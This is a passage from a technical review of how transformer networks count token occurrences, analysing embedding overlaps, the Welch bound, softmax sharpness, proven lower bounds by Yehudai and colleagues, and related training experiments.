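| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| 5 | 4.9 to 5.1 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

At μ = 0.1, all the ranges are separate, so a network can count exactly. At μ = 0.2, the ranges for 1, 2 and 3 overlap and those for 3 and 4 touch, while the ranges for higher counts remain separate.

The margin between counts k and k + 1 is the distance from the top of one range to the bottom of the next:

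(k + 1) − (L − k − 1)μ − k − (L − k)μ = 1 − (2L − 2k − 1)μ

It is smallest at k = 1, so all ranges are separate if

μ < 1/(2L − 3)

The limit on μ is 1/9 for L = 6 and 1/17, or about 0.059, for L = 10. Uniform mixing multiplies everything by 1/L, so the smallest difference between activations is (1 − (2L − 3)μ)/L. With L = 10 and μ = 0.05, this is 0.015, compared with 0.1 for orthogonal embeddings.

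The neurons for all other tokens must also stay inactive. The hardest case for the neuron of token t is a position that holds some other token s, in a sequence where t fills the remaining L − 1 positions. With a mixing weight of 1/L and a bias of −1, the neuron's input is at most μ + (L − 1 + μ)/L − 1, which is negative whenever μ < 1/(L + 1). For L of 4 or more, the condition on the margin already guarantees this bound on μ. For shorter sequences, a smaller mixing weight keeps the input negative.

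In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe nonlinear functions such as ReLU as suppressing small interference, though these functions shrink the values that remain. In the counting network, ReLU removes the interference from the inactive neurons but not from the active one, which is why the ranges matter.

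The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, because it assumes that overlaps of +μ and −μ both occur. For the three tokens at 120 degrees introduced earlier, every overlap is −1/2. The projection onto a token with count k is then k − (L − k)/2 = 1.5k − L/2, whichever other tokens are present. A constant correction therefore removes that error at a fixed length, even though the coherence of 1/2 is far above the limit. T vectors pointing to the corners of a regular simplex (the triangle's equivalent in higher dimensions) fit into T − 1 dimensions and have equal overlaps of −1/(T − 1), so fixed mixing can always save one dimension.

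### The smallest possible overlap

How small d can be depends on how small μ can be when T embeddings share d dimensions. The Welch bound gives a lower limit on μ. It follows from the dot products of all pairs of embeddings, which form a T × T table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to T. The embeddings span at most d dimensions, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least T²/d, with equality when d eigenvalues each equal T/d.

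The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries. The diagonal contributes T, and the T(T − 1) other entries contribute at most μ² each. Hence T + T(T − 1)μ² ≥ T²/d, which rearranges to

μ ≥ √((T − d) / (d(T − 1)))

For three tokens in a plane the bound is 1/2, which the vectors at 120 degrees attain.

To find the smallest d that could satisfy the condition for fixed mixing, set the right-hand side below 1/(2L − 3) and solve for d:

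d > T(2L − 3)² / ((2L − 3)² + T − 1)

For T = 32 and L = 10, the right-hand side is 28.9, so d must be at least 29, which saves at most three dimensions. As T grows, the right-hand side approaches (2L − 3)², which is 289 for L = 10, so overlapping embeddings save a large share of the dimensions only when the vocabulary is much larger than this limit.

Behrens and colleagues combine the margin with the Welch bound in a proposition that covers three cases, including fixed mixing with one neuron per token and dot-product attention with a single neuron. The attention model counts by comparing tokens. It gives each match a weight of 1 and every other token a weight equal to its overlap with the token being counted. The neuron adds these weights along a direction that all embeddings share, so the sum again lies within (L − k)μ of k, and the limit on μ is again 1/(2L − 3). An extra coordinate, equal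 to 1 for every token, can provide the shared direction, and the query and key matrices can ignore it. This raises the minimum embedding dimension from 29 to 30.

These figures assume that embeddings can attain the Welch bound, which they often cannot. Attaining it requires every pair of vectors to have the same absolute overlap, and no set of 32 vectors in 29 dimensions can attain the bound. The smallest coherence for such a set is above 0.06, slightly over the limit of 1/17 (about 0.059).

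Thirty dimensions are enough for fixed mixing. We can number the tokens from 1 to 32 and give two tokens an overlap of about −0.0517 if their numbers differ by less than 16, about +0.0517 if they differ by more, and 0 if they differ by exactly 16. With the unrounded value, the table of overlaps has rank 30 and no negative eigenvalues, so 32 vectors with these overlaps exist in 30 dimensions, and their coherence is below the limit.

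### Why dot-product attention tolerates more overlap

The third case, dot-product attention with one neuron per token, needs far fewer dimensions. Suppose attention multiplies the embedding at each position by its dot product with the position's own embedding, scaled by a small positive number a. At a position with token s, the mixed token is

x′ = e(s) + a Σₜ kₜ (e(s) · e(t)) e(t)

The neuron for s then takes the dot product with e(s), so the overlap enters a second time:

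e(s) · x′ = 1 + a (kₛ + Σ kₜ (e(s) · e(t))²)

where the last sum runs over all tokens other than s. Attention has already reduced the contribution of the wrong tokens, and the neuron reduces it again. An overlap of 0.3 leaks only 0.09 per occurrence.

Squares cannot be negative, so interference can only raise the reading. A token with count k gives a reading between k and k + (L − k)μ², and the range for the next count starts at k + 1. The tightest case is again k = 1, which gives (L − 1)μ² < 1, or

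μ < 1/√(L − 1)

For L = 10 the limit is 1/3 instead of 1/17. The other neurons stay silent if a is below (1 − μ)/L. Combining this limit with the Welch bound gives

d > T(L − 1) / (T + L − 2)

and the three cases compare as follows for T = 32 and L = 10:

| Network | Limit on μ | Smallest d by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixing, p = 32 | 1/17 | 29 |
| Dot-product attention, p = 1 | 1/17 | 30 |
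| Dot-product attention, p = 32 | 1/3 | 8 |

Behrens and colleagues print 7 in the last case, but the formula gives 7.2, which has to be rounded up to 8. The Welch bound is 0.339 at d = 7, which is above 1/3, and 0.311 at d = 8.

The bound is again unattainable at d = 8, since at most 28 vectors in eight dimensions can have equal absolute overlaps. Behrens and colleagues therefore also construct 32 embeddings explicitly in 12 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.299. The largest possible leak into a token that occurs once is 9 × 0.299² ≈ 0.80. Its reading therefore lies between 1 and 1.80, at least about 0.2 below the minimum reading of 2 for a token that occurs more than once.

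Fixed mixing cannot count exactly with embeddings this small. Even if the embeddings attained the Welch bound, which is 0.232 at d = 12, the reading for a token that occurs once could lie anywhere from −1.1 to 3.1.

### How long a sequence the embeddings allow

The same conditions give the longest sequence for a fixed embedding size. When T is much larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d. If the embeddings attain it, the condition for fixed mixing holds up to a length of about (√d + 3)/2, and the condition for dot-product attention with p = T holds up to d + 1:

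| d | Fixed mixing | Dot-product attention, p = T |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 17 |
| 64 | 5 | 65 |
| 256 | 9 | 257 |
| 1,024 | 17 | 1,025 |

The first column shows that fixed mixing with overlapping embeddings needs roughly four times as many dimensions when the length doubles. Shi and colleagues report a similar rule for reading sparse features from a hidden vector. A single linear map that recovers every combination needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features, whereas sparse optimisation can succeed with a roughly linear width. Dot-product attention also has a linear requirement, but for a different reason. Each position only needs the count of a token it already holds, so it doesn't have to search for the set of tokens that explains the mixed token.

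The limit of d + 1 is stricter than necessary. If the embeddings attain the Welch bound, all squared overlaps equal μ², and the reading is k + (L − k)μ² whichever other tokens are present. Each count k then gives a single value instead of a range, so exact counting works at any length L.

For example, there are 28 vectors with two entries equal to 3 and six equal to −1. They lie in a seven-dimensional space because their entries add up to zero, and any two have an overlap of 1/3 or −1/3 after scaling to unit length. A dot network with d = 7 and p = 28 can therefore count 28 tokens exactly at any fixed L, with a reading of (8k + L)/9. The coherence condition guarantees exact counting only up to L = 9. Fixed mixing can't use these vectors in the same way, because overlaps of 1/3 and −1/3 move its reading in opposite directions.

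This remedy does not work for large vocabularies, because at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors can have equal absolute overlaps in d dimensions. When T exceeds this number, the worst overlap must exceed its lower bound.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, gives a recipe that uses random vectors and works for any vocabulary size N. It produces N nearly orthogonal vectors, with overlaps of at most ε, in about (12/ε²) log(2N) dimensions, with a failure probability of 1/N. The required dimension grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but the constant is large. For fixed mixing at L = 10, where ε must be below 1/17, 32 tokens would need about 14,400 dimensions, and the recipe uses fewer dimensions than tokens only above roughly 39,000 tokens. For dot-product attention with ε = 1/3, that threshold is about 800 tokens.

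Typical sequences are less demanding than the worst case. In d dimensions, the overlap of two random directions is usually around 1/√d, and Svozil notes that k such contributions add up to about √(k/d) if their signs do not align. At d = 144, nine different tokens would typically shift the reading by 0.25. Nine copies of a single token shift it by about 0.75, because their contributions all have the same sign. If the readings for neighbouring counts are 1 apart, an error of 0.25 is harmless, but an error of 0.75 usually isn't.

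The sequences that Behrens and colleagues generated contain about three distinct tokens on average, so the harder case came up often. These conditions don't rule out other weights or other ways of reading the mixed token. Yehudai and colleagues, however, prove limits that hold for every choice of weights.

### Sharpening the softmax

Softmax with a start token replaces the square with an exponential, which allows far fewer embedding dimensions. Non-matching tokens no longer need scores near zero, only lower scores than matching tokens, because the sharpening factor κ, also called the inverse temperature, amplifies the difference.

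Binary codes are enough to create such a gap. Each of 32 tokens can have a different string of five entries, each +1 or −1. Two identical tokens then have a dot product of 5, and two different ones have at most 3, because every entry that differs lowers the total by 2. Two more coordinates distinguish the start token from ordinary tokens. One is 1 for every ordinary token and 0 for the start token, and the other is the reverse. The query and key matrices can combine them so that every ordinary token's score for the start token is 5, the same as for a matching token.

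For a token with count k, the start token's weight is then

w = 1 / (k + 1 + R), where R is at most (L − k)e^(−2κ)

The term R is what remains of the non-matching tokens. A single neuron that reads the start token's coordinate receives exactly w. If R were zero, w would be 1/(k + 1), as in the earlier construction. Interference can only lower it, and neighbouring counts stay apart as long as R is below 1. The worst case is again k = 1, which requires

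κ > ½ log(L − 1)

This means κ above 1.1 for L = 10, above 2.3 for L = 100 and above 3.5 for L = 1,000. At L = 10 and κ = 1, the weight for a count of 1 can fall to 0.311, while the weight for a count of 2 can be as high as 0.333, so the ranges overlap. At κ = 2, the lowest weight for a count of 1 rises to 0.462, and the ranges no longer overlap.

Behrens and colleagues prove that weights of this kind count exactly with p = 1 if d is at least ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding up. For T = 32 the formula gives 6 + 2 = 8, although they state 7. Seven dimensions are enough for the version described here, because there are 32 different five-entry codes, one for each token, and the start token does not need its own. For a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives 12 dimensions.

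This result helps explain why freezing the embeddings at random values hurt bos with softmax more than the other versions when d was below T. Among 32 random directions in eight dimensions, the closest pair typically has an overlap of around 0.87. If a match has a score of 1, κ must exceed about 17 at L = 10 to separate such a pair. The five-entry codes, scaled to unit length, have a largest overlap of 0.6, so a κ above 5.5 is enough.

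### Four dimensions for any vocabulary

The two-dimensional embeddings mentioned earlier, which can represent any number of tokens if precision is unlimited, rely on the same sharpening. The largest overlap between different unit vectors in a set is below 1, so a large enough κ can separate a match from even the closest neighbour. The two coordinates for the start token bring the total to four dimensions.

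Suppose the T tokens of the vocabulary lie on a circle of radius 1, with neighbours 1/T of a radian apart. Two neighbours have a dot product of cos(1/T), or about 1 − 1/(2T²), while a token's dot product with itself is 1. The gap is therefore proportional to 1/T², not 1/T as Behrens and colleagues state. Separating the counts then requires κ above about 2T² log(L − 1), which is about 4,500 for T = 32 and L = 10. Spreading the 32 tokens around the whole circle reduces this to about 114, but the required κ still grows with T².

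Numerical precision also limits vocabulary size. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a number that differs from 1 by less than 1/2²⁵ rounds to 1. If neighbouring tokens are 1/T of a radian apart, the score between them rounds to 1 once T exceeds 4,096. Attention then can't distinguish a token from its neighbour, and multiplying the scores by a larger κ can't restore the difference.

Training does not find the four-dimensional solution. To reach it, the embeddings would have to spread out so that no two tokens nearly coincide, while the attention scores grow by a factor of thousands. Until the scores are that large, attention barely distinguishes between tokens with nearby embeddings, so a small change in the model's weights brings little improvement.

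### Trained networks that count too high

To see how counting fails when d is small, Behrens and colleagues computed confusion matrices for trained dot networks. These matrices, which tabulate true counts against predicted ones, showed that the networks overcounted.

This may be because a dot network that reads each token along its own embedding adds the squared overlap of every other token in the sequence, which can only increase the reading. The Welch calculation bounds the average squared overlap as well as the largest, so no arrangement of embeddings can avoid this increase. For T = 32 and d = 4, the average over all pairs is at least 0.226. At that minimum, a token that occurs once alongside nine others would have an average reading of about 3 instead of 1.

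This explanation is incomplete because the output layer could learn to subtract the average interference. The network would then overcount some tokens and undercount others, since some tokens overlap more than others. The trained networks still overcounted, which suggests that their output layers did not fully make this correction. If the explanation is right, errors should also be largest for rare tokens, because other tokens fill more of the sequence, while a token that fills the whole sequence has no interference.

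## Proven limits on counting with a small embedding

With a start token and a sharp softmax, a network can count exactly in about log₂ T dimensions. Yehudai and colleagues nevertheless describe d = T as the boundary between transformers that can count and those that cannot. The current, rewritten version of their 2024 paper has four theorems about what a small embedding rules out, two on query count and two on the most frequent element.

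### The error of the Histogram solution

Theorem 4.2 applies only to the Histogram solution. If T is at least 2d, then for any choice of embeddings there is an input on which the solution's projection onto the counted token's embedding differs from the true count by at least 0.25√L.

The proof starts from the Welch bound, which guarantees that among 2d or more unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair has an overlap of at least 1/√(2d − 1) in absolute value. Suppose tokens A and B have such a pair of embeddings, and a sequence contains L/2 copies of each. Projecting the sum of the sequence's embeddings onto e(B) should give L/2, but the copies of A shift the result by L/2 times the overlap, so the error is at least L/(2√(2d − 1)). Yehudai and colleagues then set L = d, which makes the error at least 0.35√L. With d = L = 1,024, the overlap is at least 0.022 and the error at least 11.

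The square root comes from setting L = d. For a fixed embedding size, the error grows in proportion to L, so it can be harmless for short sequences. For example, if 2,048 embeddings in 1,024 dimensions attained the Welch bound, a sequence of 20 tokens could shift the projection by at most 0.42, and rounding would still give the right count.

The theorem also applies to the raw projection, not the network's final answer, and a large error in the reading need not make the answer wrong. In the earlier example of 28 tokens in seven dimensions, which satisfies T ≥ 2d, the reading for a token that occurs once in a sequence of 100 is 12, an error of 11. The network still counts exactly because each count gives a different reading. It uses dot-product attention, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

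In the 2024 version, Yehudai and colleagues conclude from the theorem that "any solution will incur an error that grows with the context size". The proof supports this only for the Histogram solution.

### Tokens whose embeddings lie close together

Theorem 4.5 applies to any network that answers query count with a single number. It relies on the network's Lipschitz constant K, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. If two tokens have nearly the same embedding, a network with a modest K must give nearly the same answer for both, even when their counts are very different.

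How close the closest pair must be follows from a packing argument. Suppose all T embeddings have length at most R, and let δ be the smallest distance between any two. Balls of radius δ/2 around the embeddings don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius R + δ/2. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so T(δ/2)^d ≤ (R + δ/2)^d, which rearranges to

δ ≤ 2R / (T^(1/d) − 1)

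Now take L copies of one token of the closest pair, and ask how often that token occurs. The answer is L. If we ask about the other token of the pair, the answer is 0. Only one embedding has changed, by δ, so the two outputs differ by at most Kδ. At least one of them must therefore be wrong by

(L − Kδ)/2 ≥ L/2 − KR / (T^(1/d) − 1)

If the query is itself the last token of the sequence, the two answers are L and 1, and L − 1 replaces L.

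The bound is strong when T^(1/d) is large. Yehudai and colleagues comment that T^(1/d) approaches 1 as T grows, but this is the wrong way round. It grows with T, and it approaches 1 when d grows. For T = 512 and R = 1, the packing argument gives:

| d | T^(1/d) − 1 | Upper limit on the smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.76 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 4.2 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 19.5 |
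| 512 | 0.012 | 163 |

Two points in a ball of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the limit is uninformative from d = 9 onwards. In general, it becomes uninformative once d reaches log₂ T, which is 5 for a vocabulary of 32 and 17 for the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3 70B. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect difficulty with counting only when d is below about log₂ T, and its formula has no threshold at d = T.

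The appendix contains a second estimate of the smallest distance, based on the Welch bound, which would matter for larger d. As printed, it is incorrect. The Welch bound guarantees that some pair of vectors has a large absolute overlap, but that overlap may be negative, in which case the two vectors are far apart. For example, four unit vectors at the corners of a square in the plane are at least 1.41 apart, while the estimate puts some pair within 0.92. Even if the estimate were correct, it would change smoothly through d = T. For T = 512, it falls only from 1.41 at d = 512 to 1.33 at d = 64.

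### The same argument at any depth

Theorem 5.2 uses the packing argument for the most frequent element, and because it treats the network as a black box with Lipschitz constant K, it holds for any number of layers. One sequence has L copies of a token, and the other has L/2 copies of that token and L/2 copies of its nearest neighbour. The right answers are L and L/2. The two inputs differ by δ at each of L/2 positions, which is a total distance of δ√(L/2), so

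K ≥ √(L/2) / δ ≥ √(L/2) (T^(1/d) − 1) / (2R)

In the last step of the proof, Yehudai and colleagues drop the −1 and state that K must be at least of order √L · T^(1/d)/R. This is still true up to a constant factor, because δ cannot exceed 2R. But the simplified bound looks more informative than it is, because when d is at least log₂ T, the factor T^(1/d) lies between 1 and 2 and the bound hardly depends on the vocabulary size.

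Even with a large embedding, the required K still grows with L. Orthogonal embeddings of length 1 are √2 apart, so with d = T the same two sequences require K to be at least √L/2, or 50 for L = 10,000. Query count is more demanding on K than most frequent element, because changing one token can change the query count by L − 1, which requires K ≥ (L − 1)/δ, while it changes the highest count by at most 1.

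Yehudai and colleagues treat a large K as a sign that training will fail, because a large K requires large weights. This is plausible for a single layer, but the Lipschitz constants of successive layers can multiply, so a three-layer network can reach K = 2,000 if each layer magnifies differences by a factor of about 13.

The argument also assumes that the network outputs the count as a number. A classification network's answer can jump from 1 to L when one score overtakes another, so K for the scores need not grow with L. If the correct count's score must exceed every other score by at least m, the difference between the scores for L and 1 must change by at least 2m between the two queries. That difference therefore needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 2m/δ. Moving the embeddings closer together still raises this bound, but lengthening the sequence does not unless the scores for neighbouring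 counts also move closer together.

### What small distances cost in attention

For dot-product attention with softmax, we can calculate the cost of close embeddings directly. Two unit vectors at distance δ have a dot product of 1 − δ²/2. The construction with a start token works if the sharpness κ is large enough to separate a match from the closest other token, which means

κ > 2 log(L − 1) / δ²

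The table applies this to a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a sequence length of 1,000. The last column gives the minimum K for a network that outputs the count as a number. The dimensions exclude the two coordinates that distinguish the start token.

| Embeddings | d | Smallest distance | κ must exceed | K must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 128,000 | 1.41 | 6.9 | 706 |
| Codes of 17 entries, each +1 or −1, scaled to length 1 | 17 | 0.49 | 59 | 2,060 |
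| Evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 0.00005 | 5.7 billion | 20 million |

Reducing the embedding from 128,000 dimensions to 17 multiplies the required sharpness by about 8.5, and reducing it from 17 to 2 multiplies it by about 100 million. The theorems are consistent with the constructions of Behrens and colleagues because they permit counting in very few dimensions if the network can have large enough weights and compute precisely enough. The required weights are still moderate down to about log₂ T dimensions.

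A formula from Yehudai and colleagues themselves leads to the same conclusion. For CountAttend, their construction that reads the count from an attention weight, they estimate the necessary sharpness when the embeddings are random. It is of order

log(2L) / (1 − √(log T / d))

which is harmless for large d and grows without limit as d falls towards log T. The formula has no threshold at d = T. CountAttend's other cost, a feed-forward layer that widens with L, depends on neither d nor T.

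### Set disjointness and the most frequent element

Theorem 5.1 is based on counting bits instead of distances. It applies to one-layer transformers that find the count of the most frequent token and have a feed-forward network of any width and depth after the attention layer. If the transformer has h attention heads that each output d numbers, and it stores each number in b bits, then d × h × b must be at least of order min(T, L).

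The proof relies on set disjointness, a classic problem in communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together. Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and want to know whether both have a 1 at the same position. (If each string marks the members of a set, the question is whether the two sets overlap.) Yehudai and colleagues use a lower bound from Andrew Yao's 1979 work, which is that any deterministic procedure needs at least n bits of communication.

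To turn this into a counting problem, take a vocabulary with three tokens for each position i, called sᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ. Alice writes sᵢ where her bit is 1 and yᵢ where it is 0. Bob writes sᵢ where his bit is 1 and zᵢ where it is 0. If Alice holds 101 and Bob holds 011, the combined sequence is

s₁ y₂ s₃ z₁ s₂ s₃

Here s₃ occurs twice because both strings have a 1 in the third position. If Bob's last bit were 0, he would write z₃ instead and all six tokens would be different. The highest count is therefore 2 if the sets overlap and 1 if they don't.

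A one-layer transformer that could find the highest count would let Alice and Bob solve their problem by simulating it. The final position holds a fixed query token that both know. The simulation has three messages:

1. For each head, Alice adds up the exponentials of the attention scores for her half of the sequence and sends Bob the total, which takes hb bits.
2. Bob adds the exponentials for his half and sends back the complete denominator of the softmax, which takes another hb bits.
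3. Alice computes her half of each head's weighted sum of values and sends it to Bob, which takes dhb bits.

Bob adds his own half and runs the feed-forward network. This step needs no communication, so even an enormous feed-forward network does not help. The protocol uses (d + 2)hb bits of communication in total, which must be at least n. The sequence has 2n tokens and the vocabulary about 3n, so n can be as large as the smaller of L/2 and T/3.

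This impossibility result holds however the network was trained and however large its weights are, but it sets a minimum number of bits, not dimensions. With one head and 16-bit numbers, it excludes only embedding dimensions below about T/48. For T = 32 it excludes nothing, since n is 10 and even d = 1 gives 48 bits. Llama 3 70B has 8,192 dimensions of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits, three times the roughly 42,700 that the theorem requires for its vocabulary. In the 2024 version, Yehudai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that one layer cannot solve the task if d is below T. That is stronger than what they prove, although d must grow in proportion to T if the precision is fixed and sequences are long enough.

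### A whole tally in one number

The theorem has to account for precision because, with enough of it, a one-dimensional embedding can store every count. For example, let e(A) = 1, e(B) = 10, e(C) = 100 and e(D) = 1,000. The embeddings of A B D D B B add up to 2,031, whose digits, from right to left, are the counts of A, B, C and D. This works for any sequence of up to nine tokens.

For sequences of six tokens over these four letters, there are 84 possible totals. A ReLU layer with 83 neurons can compute a piecewise linear function that takes any chosen values at 84 inputs, so it can map each total to its largest digit, which is the exact count of the most frequent element. The histogram task can also be solved this way. If attention multiplies every embedding by 0.0001 before summing, the residual connection makes the mixed tokens 1.2031 at the A, 10.2031 at each B and 1,000.2031 at each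 D. Each number identifies the token at its position and contains the complete tally.

This solution solves both tasks exactly with d = 1, so d ≥ T is not necessary for exact counting unless precision and feed-forward width are also limited. Training is unlikely to find it, however. With 32 tokens, each mixed token would need around 64 decimal digits, or more than 200 bits, and the feed-forward layer would need a neuron for nearly every possible input.

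The two tasks differ in how much information has to pass through attention. To find the most frequent element, the last position must receive information about every candidate token. In the histogram task, each position needs only the count of its own token. If Alice and Bob both know the token, Alice can send her count in about log₂ L bits. The set disjointness argument therefore gives no comparable bound for query count, and Behrens and colleagues' constructions do not conflict with it.

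Yehudai and colleagues suggest a two-layer design that can also find the most frequent element with a small embedding, although in the 2024 version of their paper they conjecture that two layers also fail when d is below T.

The first layer can use the start-token construction, which gives each position a number close to 1/(k + 1), where k is the count of its token. The last position then attends most strongly to the positions with the smallest such number and copies that number into a spare coordinate. Ties don't matter because the tied positions hold nearly the same value. The network needs about log₂ T + 3 dimensions, so the conjecture is false unless it also limits the attention scores. The scores in the second layer must be large because 1/(k + 1) changes little from one high count to the next.

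### Counting properties for inputs of any length

Later work has examined what transformers can count, but not how small the embedding can be. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can answer any yes-or-no question that combines polynomial inequalities in the token counts, such as whether the number of Bs times the number of Ds is at least 5. The result holds for a fixed vocabulary and inputs of any length, and the network needs neither positional encodings nor a causal mask.

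Two layers of plain averaging are enough for that product. Sälzer and colleagues add an end marker to every input, so A B D D B B has seven tokens. The first layer gives every position the share of Bs, 3/7. The feed-forward layer passes this value on only at positions that hold a D, as an inventory neuron would. The second layer averages again, which gives 2/7 × 3/7 = 6/49. The end marker's share, 1/7, provides the same fixed unit as a start token, so the network can compare 6/49 with 5/49 without needing the length.

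Sälzer and colleagues note that their main results also hold when the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with the input length. This has limited relevance to small embeddings, because a theorem for a fixed vocabulary allows the embedding to be as large as the construction requires.

Counting tasks can be difficult even when the vocabulary is small. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a given letter occurs an even number of times in a string of As and Bs. Two dimensions are enough to give the two letters orthogonal embeddings. But several studies cited by Sälzer and colleagues found that transformers learn to tell which letter is in the majority but do not learn parity efficiently. One explanation is that parity is more sensitive to individual letters. Changing any single letter reverses the answer to parity, but it can change the majority only when the counts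 are nearly equal.

### From existence to learning

None of these results establishes what training will find. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues partly address this question for C-RASP, the counting language in which a histogram program keeps one counter per token. They ask how many labelled examples a large "student" transformer needs to learn what a smaller "teacher" network computes, if the teacher implements a C-RASP program.

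Their learning procedure is called Guess and Check. It draws all the weights at random from a finite set of Q allowed values and repeats this until a draw classifies every training example correctly. The chance that a random student behaves exactly like the teacher depends on how many of its weights must take particular values. If that number is M, then

N ≥ (M log Q + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure. For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to the student's width times its depth, although the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

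This is a considerable saving for the language of balanced brackets, whose program has nine variables. The theorem is much less useful for counting with a large vocabulary, because the student must be at least as wide as the teacher, and the histogram program needs a width of about 6T. If the student is only that wide, M includes essentially every weight in its layers, and the saving disappears. The theorem doesn't cover students with d below T, because the known teacher does not fit inside them.

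Guess and Check also differs greatly from gradient descent. Random draws would take an astronomical number of attempts to find even a small network that counts, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report no experiments. The bound covers how well a network generalises once it fits the training data, not whether Adam will reach such a network when it starts from random weights and the embedding is smaller than the vocabulary.

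## Larger vocabularies, longer sequences and pretrained language models

Most of the trained networks described so far read ten tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 32. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers on larger problems, with sequence lengths L of 50, 100 and 200 and vocabulary sizes T from 16 to 512. The embedding dimension d was 16, 32 or 64. The task was query count, in which the network reports how often a given token occurs in the sequence. Each network trained for 3,000 steps with batches of 512, or about 1.5 million sequences, and each experiment used five random seeds.

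These networks have layer normalisation and learned positional embeddings, so they are closer to ordinary language models than the one-layer model is. Their exact design is unclear because Yehudai and colleagues call them encoder-decoder transformers in the results and decoder-only transformers in the appendix. The difference matters little in theory, because the last position can attend to every token even with a causal mask, but it could affect training.

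### Dividing the error by the expected count

Yehudai and colleagues draw tokens uniformly at random, so a given token occurs L/T times on average. At L = 100, this is 6.25 times for a vocabulary of 16 and 0.2 times for a vocabulary of 512. A network that always answered 0 would be off by only 0.2 on average at T = 512, so the plain error makes large vocabularies look easy. To correct for this, they divide the average error by the expected count, so a value of 0.1 means the network is typically off by 10% of the expected count.

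They give two formulas for the expected count. The main text uses L/T. The appendix uses L/T + 1, because the data generator puts at least one copy of the queried token into every sequence. For small vocabularies the choice hardly matters, but for large ones it changes the picture. The table shows the error of a guesser that always gives the average count, at L = 100:

| T | L/T | Average error of the guess | Divided by L/T | Divided by L/T + 1 |
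|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.25 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 512 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.64 | 0.27 |

Yehudai and colleagues use such a guesser as their baseline and write that it improves as the vocabulary grows. With the first formula, the guesser gets steadily worse, and with the second it improves only once T exceeds about 70. A network whose error "reaches the baseline" therefore performs at a different level at each vocabulary size.

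### A steady decline instead of a threshold

In their abstract, Yehudai and colleagues report "a strict performance drop at the theoretical threshold", meaning d = T, but in their results section they describe a more gradual change. The error is well below the baseline for small vocabularies, rises steadily as T grows, and meets the baseline once T is sufficiently larger than d. Networks with d = 64 degrade much more slowly than those with d = 16.

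In theory, we should expect a gradual decline, since none of the proven bounds on query count jumps at d = T. But crowded embeddings may not be the only cause. Each network is trained on the same number of sequences, so with one query per sequence, each token is the query about 96,000 times at T = 16 and only 3,000 times at T = 512. At T = 512 and L = 50, about 91% of those queries have the answer 1, which leaves roughly 270 examples per token for learning to count higher. Behrens and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling sequences so that all counts are equally common.

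Accuracy in their own experiments also depended on the amount of training. When they raised the sequence length to 30 without training for longer, accuracy fell even at sizes where exact solutions exist.

Yehudai and colleagues tested larger networks at L = 100 and d = 64. Adding layers and attention heads lowered the error and delayed the decline in performance, but the performance of every configuration still approached the baseline as T grew. Behrens and colleagues found that depth had even less effect in their setting, where two-layer networks succeeded and failed at much the same sizes as one-layer networks.

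Crowding cannot fully explain why these networks struggle to find the most frequent element. Yehudai and colleagues used networks with three layers and three heads at L = 50, and the networks barely beat the baseline even at T = 16. All three embedding sizes are at least 16, so the tokens could have had orthogonal embeddings. The networks therefore had enough room to tally the tokens but did not learn to find the largest count.

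### Longer sequences than in training

A network that has learned to count should also count correctly in longer sequences. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks on T = 32 and L = 50 and tested them on sequences of up to 400 tokens. The error rose sharply as soon as the sequences were longer than 50 tokens.

Both counting algorithms should have trouble with sequences longer than those they were trained on. An inventory that averages the sequence has the training length L built into its output layer, so it halves every count when the length doubles. Relation-based counting with a start token and a sharp softmax does better, because the start token's weight is close to 1/(k + 1) at any length, where k is the count. But the output layer still has to turn that weight into a count, and if it has one class for each count up to 50, the closest it can get to 60 is 50.

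A class that never occurred in training is hardly more useful than a missing one. With 400 tokens and T = 32, the queried token occurs about 13 times on average. Counts of 13 or more are so rare in 50-token sequences that they probably never occurred in the 1.5 million training sequences.

Yehudai and colleagues conclude that the networks did not learn the general algorithm, but their test cannot establish this because the networks use learned absolute positional embeddings. Training never adjusted the vectors for positions 51 to 400, so even a network with a perfect counting method would receive unfamiliar inputs there. A fairer test would train the networks on sequences of varying length, or leave out the positional embeddings and add a start token.

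### Tokens the network has never seen

The two algorithms differ more when the new element is a token. The inventory-based algorithm has no neuron for the new token, and the neurons for other tokens respond only if its embedding overlaps with the embeddings of those tokens.

Relation-based counting can handle a new token if its embedding follows the same pattern as the rest. Suppose a network with a start token uses the binary-code construction with only 20 of the 32 possible five-entry codes. A new token with one of the unused codes matches itself and differs from all the others, so the same weights count it correctly without any training.

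An ordinary embedding table does not provide such a pattern, because the row for an unseen token still holds its random starting values. Yehudai and colleagues therefore tried representing each token either as a number on a continuous scale or as a fixed random vector. Both versions counted unseen tokens successfully, while the standard version failed completely. This suggests that the networks compared tokens, since a list of the 32 training tokens would not have helped them count unseen ones.

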